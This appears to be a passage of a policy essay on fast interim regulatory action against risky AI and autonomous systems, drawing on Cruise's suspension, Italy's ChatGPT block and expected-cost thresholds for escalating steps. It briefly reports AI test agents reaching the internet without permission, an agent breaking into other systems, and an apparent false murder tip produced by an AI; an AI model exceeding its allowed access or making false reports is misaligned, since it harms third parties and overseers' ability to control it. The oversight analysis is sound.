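By contrast, before the Commission can fine a developer, it has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The interim power avoids that wait, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model whose developer seems to have followed the law. The AI Office can then use its ordinary power to demand changes, which Christoph says also covers serious systemic risk. A developer might challenge the interim power, because the regulation is based mainly on two articles of the AI Act about evaluations and fines.

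On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of using the Commission's strongest powers, saying that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

Staffing may limit governments more than the law does. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities were further behind. Citing a European Parliament briefing, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance.

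### Cruise: suspended after 22 days

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV could then only suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV considered either step too drastic and instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

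On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise staff summarised the crash for NHTSA the next morning without mentioning the dragging, and a technical problem stopped that part of the video from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report, even in an update ten days after the crash.

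The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. The grounds in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) include that the vehicles were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. The DMV acted much faster than NHTSA had with Autopilot, partly because it had to find only an unreasonable risk to the public, not a design defect.

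Cruise never got its driverless permits back. It replaced much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff, Fortune (2024) reported. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. On 10 December, GM (2024) said it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and resources the work would take. The suspension probably contributed to that decision, but so did the cost of the business.

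The danger was real, but the DMV had no option between a voluntary deal and a shutdown. Halving the fleet roughly halved the opportunities for a crash but left each car's behaviour unchanged. A safety driver in every car might well have prevented the dragging.

The DMV's only other action against a driverless-car company shows the drawback of withdrawing a company's whole permit. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign, and the DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Rounding errors had made the car's software switch itself off. NHTSA later accepted the company's fix and concluded that the three affected cars did not have to leave the road permanently. Pony.ai did not get a permit back until late 2022, and the new permit required a safety driver on board.

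California has since filled the gap. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can require a safety driver or limit a fleet's size, hours, locations, speeds and weather conditions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it fixed the problem. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes a milder tool, a notice that requires a company to provide information about traffic violations or risky behaviour.

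These rules took 20 months from first draft to adoption and arrived 30 months after the suspension. A government that wants to have several small steps available in an emergency therefore has to create them well beforehand.

### ChatGPT in Italy: a 29-day block and a fine that failed

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a breach, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, barred OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. The order was provisional and took effect immediately. The authority's president issued it alone because he considered it urgent, and the other commissioners ratified it on 8 April.

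The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the authority published its terms in *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven conditions by 30 April, including explaining how it used people's data, letting them object and asking users their age. Two further duties had later deadlines. DW reported that the service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI made changes that included clearer information and new opt-out rights.

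The block lasted 29 days and led to real changes, but none of the nine measures dealt with the security fault behind the breach. The authority used an urgent power mainly to correct problems that had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier. That may have been good for users, but it weakens the case that the matter could not wait for a hearing.

The authority had less success with the slower part of the case. It decided on 2 November 2024 to fine OpenAI €15 million and announced the fine on 20 December, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

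In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court held that Italy should have handed the OpenAI case to Ireland's regulator. Under the GDPR, a company with one base in the EU normally answers to that country's regulator, and Ireland's had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court did not examine whether OpenAI broke the law. An appeal was still possible the next day, when the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) covered the ruling.

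In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. In *Establish, Then Escape*, legal scholars doubt that it can, because the alleged breaches ended before OpenAI's subsidiary had any recognised role. If they are right, a company could escape every pending fine in Europe by opening an office just before the decision. Three years after the breach, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI's conduct was legal.

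The judgment also mentions an exception to the one-base rule for urgent cases. Any national authority concerned can then take temporary measures to protect people in its own country, but the GDPR limits these to three months. A quick temporary order may therefore be legally safer than a large fine 19 months later.

### How sure an authority needs to be

Both authorities acted before they had finished investigating. How much certainty such a step requires depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting if it isn't, and H the harm that acting would avoid if it is, after subtracting the cost of the step itself. On average, acting gains p × H and loses (1 − p) × C. It is better than doing nothing when the gain is larger, which means when

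p > C / (C + H)

If a two-week restriction on an email agent would cost businesses €2 million and would avoid €38 million of harm, the authority should act once p is above 2/40, or 5%, even if it thinks the danger is unlikely. If the restriction cost as much as the harm it could avoid, p would have to exceed 50%.

Officials will rarely know C and H precisely, and some harms are hard to express in money. The rule is still useful because officials who apply it have to estimate the damage from waiting as well as the damage from a mistake. It also helps with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long, because officials can set different standards of proof for different steps.

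### What one warning is worth

People easily overestimate p when a test raises an alarm. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 signals of possible danger, of which 1% are real. Its check flags 90% of the real dangers but also 5% of the rest.

- Of the 100 real dangers, the check flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 false ones, it flags 495.
- In total it flags 585, so p after one flag is 90/585, or about 15%.

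The check is fairly accurate, but false signals are so much more common than real ones that most of its flags are wrong. The authority then runs a second, independent and equally accurate check on the 585 flagged signals. It flags 81 of the 90 real dangers and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so p rises to about 77% for a signal that both checks flag. If the second check doesn't flag the signal, p falls to about 2%.

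The assumed share of real signals matters a great deal:

| Share of signals that are real | p after one flag | p after two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Nobody knows this share for AI. In aviation, NASA issues about one alert for every 280 voluntary reports, so 1% is not absurdly low. An authority could estimate its own figure by recording how each signal turned out.

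Requiring a second check also takes time and raises the number of real dangers missed from ten of the 100 to 19. So after the first flag, the authority should take a step that imposes little burden, and keep the more burdensome ones for later.

### From a request for logs to a withdrawal

The ladder below applies the rule to an invented AI product. C and H differ from step to step because a stronger step usually prevents more harm but does more damage if it is a mistake.

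| Step | C (€ million) | H (€ million) | Act when p exceeds | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the company to hand over logs and usage figures | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5% | An unchecked signal (1%) |
| Restrict one function for two weeks | 2 | 38 | 5% | One flag (15%) |
| Suspend the product for a month | 40 | 60 | 40% | Two independent flags (77%) |
| Withdraw the product permanently | 900 | 100 | 90% | Three independent flags (98%) |

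After one flag, restricting the function would gain about €4 million on average, while suspending the whole product would lose about €25 million. After two flags, suspending the product becomes the better choice. If several steps pass the test, the authority should take the one with the highest expected gain, which isn't always the strongest.

The authority would still restrict 495 safe products for every 90 dangerous ones, which is tolerable only if the restrictions end quickly. The second check would clear 470 of the 495, so finishing it in one week instead of two would halve the harm from most false alarms. Halving C for the restriction would also lower the threshold for imposing it from 5% to under 3%, so the authority could act on weaker evidence.

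The figures are averages across society, but the loss from each mistake falls on one company. A small company that loses its main product for a month may not survive, and its customers may have no substitute. C should include those losses. For a system that hospitals rely on, even a short suspension could do more harm than it was meant to prevent.

### When two checks make the same mistake

The second check raises p from 15% to 77% only if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it repeats the first check's errors, p stays at 15%. If a shared fault makes the second check wrongly flag half of the 495 false alarms, about 248 false alarms remain alongside the 81 real dangers, and p is only 25%. An authority that believed p was 77% would then suspend the product and lose about €15 million on average.

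Shared faults are easy to overlook. Two laboratories may use the same simulated network with the same setup error, or two newspapers may rely on the same anonymous official. Shared faults can also lead agencies to underestimate a danger, as when two of them rely on a company's account of a crash and the company leaves out the worst part.

The EU's new procedures make it harder for a developer to influence an independent evaluation of its model. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It can also demand as much access to the model as the developer's own employees have, and require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. But an expert with no ties to the developer could still reuse a faulty test.

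The best second check uses a different kind of evidence. If a laboratory test suggests that an agent breaks into other systems, the authority could look for unexplained logins in the records of organisations whose systems the agent might have entered. An error in the laboratory's setup would be unlikely to affect those records.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Even a small step takes time if officials have to design it during an emergency. They can instead debate it beforehand and agree on what will trigger it, as with the stock market's trading pauses.

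California's new rules for driverless cars come close to this. A local emergency official can send companies an electronic order to keep out of an area, and they must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. The official still decides when to send the order, but nobody has to negotiate the companies' response. The DMV can also act on another agency's finding when the US Department of Transportation puts a vehicle on its out-of-service list.

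Liu recommends triggers for robots and their effects on jobs, so that governments act promptly on what they observe. A trigger for AI agents might apply when an agent under test reaches the internet or another organisation's system without permission. The developer would then stop that type of test within 24 hours, preserve the logs and notify the authority. The stop would end after 14 days unless the authority extended it.

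This trigger would have stopped the OpenAI tests for at least two weeks after their agents reached the internet in late May 2026, provided the team that saw it happen knew the rule and had the authority to stop the work. It would not have affected Anthropic's false murder tip, because nobody noticed the tip at the time.

Europe may not need a new law to introduce such a trigger. A developer could offer it as a commitment, which the Commission can make binding, and the new regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments. In California, the attorney general's binding agreement with OpenAI shows that a settlement can include security promises, though it covers only one company.

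### What could go wrong

Officials may set the trigger so low that engineers stop harmless tests every week and come to resent the rule, or so high that it never applies, much as California's reporting threshold did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can calibrate the trigger properly before using it, so the first version should run as a trial and require only a step that takes little effort. After six months the authority could publish how often the trigger applied and how many of the cases were real. A trial is least useful for rare disasters, because a few months without one are little evidence that the level is right.

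Companies may also game the trigger. If it is an unauthorised login, a developer could give its test agents permission to log in almost anywhere. If it is a number of incidents, a developer could report ten incidents as one. The authority can reduce this by using evidence the company doesn't control, such as reports from the organisations an agent entered, and by auditing some cases at random. It should also remain free to act when the trigger hasn't been met. Misreporting needs its own penalty. The DMV, for example, could suspend a permit for misrepresentation alone.

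A more serious problem is that companies may not report incidents if they expect a report to lead to a restriction. If the restriction would cost a company 2 million in dollars or euros, the company saves money by hiding the incident whenever the expected penalty is smaller. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be too low even if the state discovered every hidden incident. The EU's maximum fine, which is at least €15 million, would be enough if the chance of discovery were above about 13% and the AI Office imposed the maximum. Governments can also encourage honest reporting by protecting early reports from use in court and by starting with mild steps. Under the ladder, a first report would normally lead only to a request for logs.

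Fast action gives the company less chance to defend itself. In April 2023 a contributor to the mailing list of Nexa, an Italian internet research centre, objected that the ChatGPT order carried only the president's signature and gave no reasons for its extraordinary urgency. The objection was fair. The order should have explained why a ten-day delay was acceptable but a slightly longer one was not. The best answer is to hold the hearing soon after the decision instead of before it. OpenAI met the authority within six days, and the other commissioners reviewed the order within nine. Any urgent order against an AI company could come with written reasons, a hearing within a week and a quick route to a judge. These safeguards still protect the company less than a full hearing beforehand, so they are enough only for steps that the authority can undo.

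Finally, a temporary measure can become permanent because nobody reviews it. Cruise's suspension had no end date, and the company could return only after satisfying the DMV. The article that gives the European Commission its interim power sets no time limit, so the Commission would have to write one into each decision. An end date forces officials to collect new evidence and decide again, preferably with somebody other than the original decision-maker involved. But if a measure expires automatically, a dangerous product can return to use because officials were too busy to review it. That risk is probably worth taking for a restriction on one function, but a suspension after a serious injury should instead have a compulsory review by a fixed date, with a written decision to lift, change or extend it.
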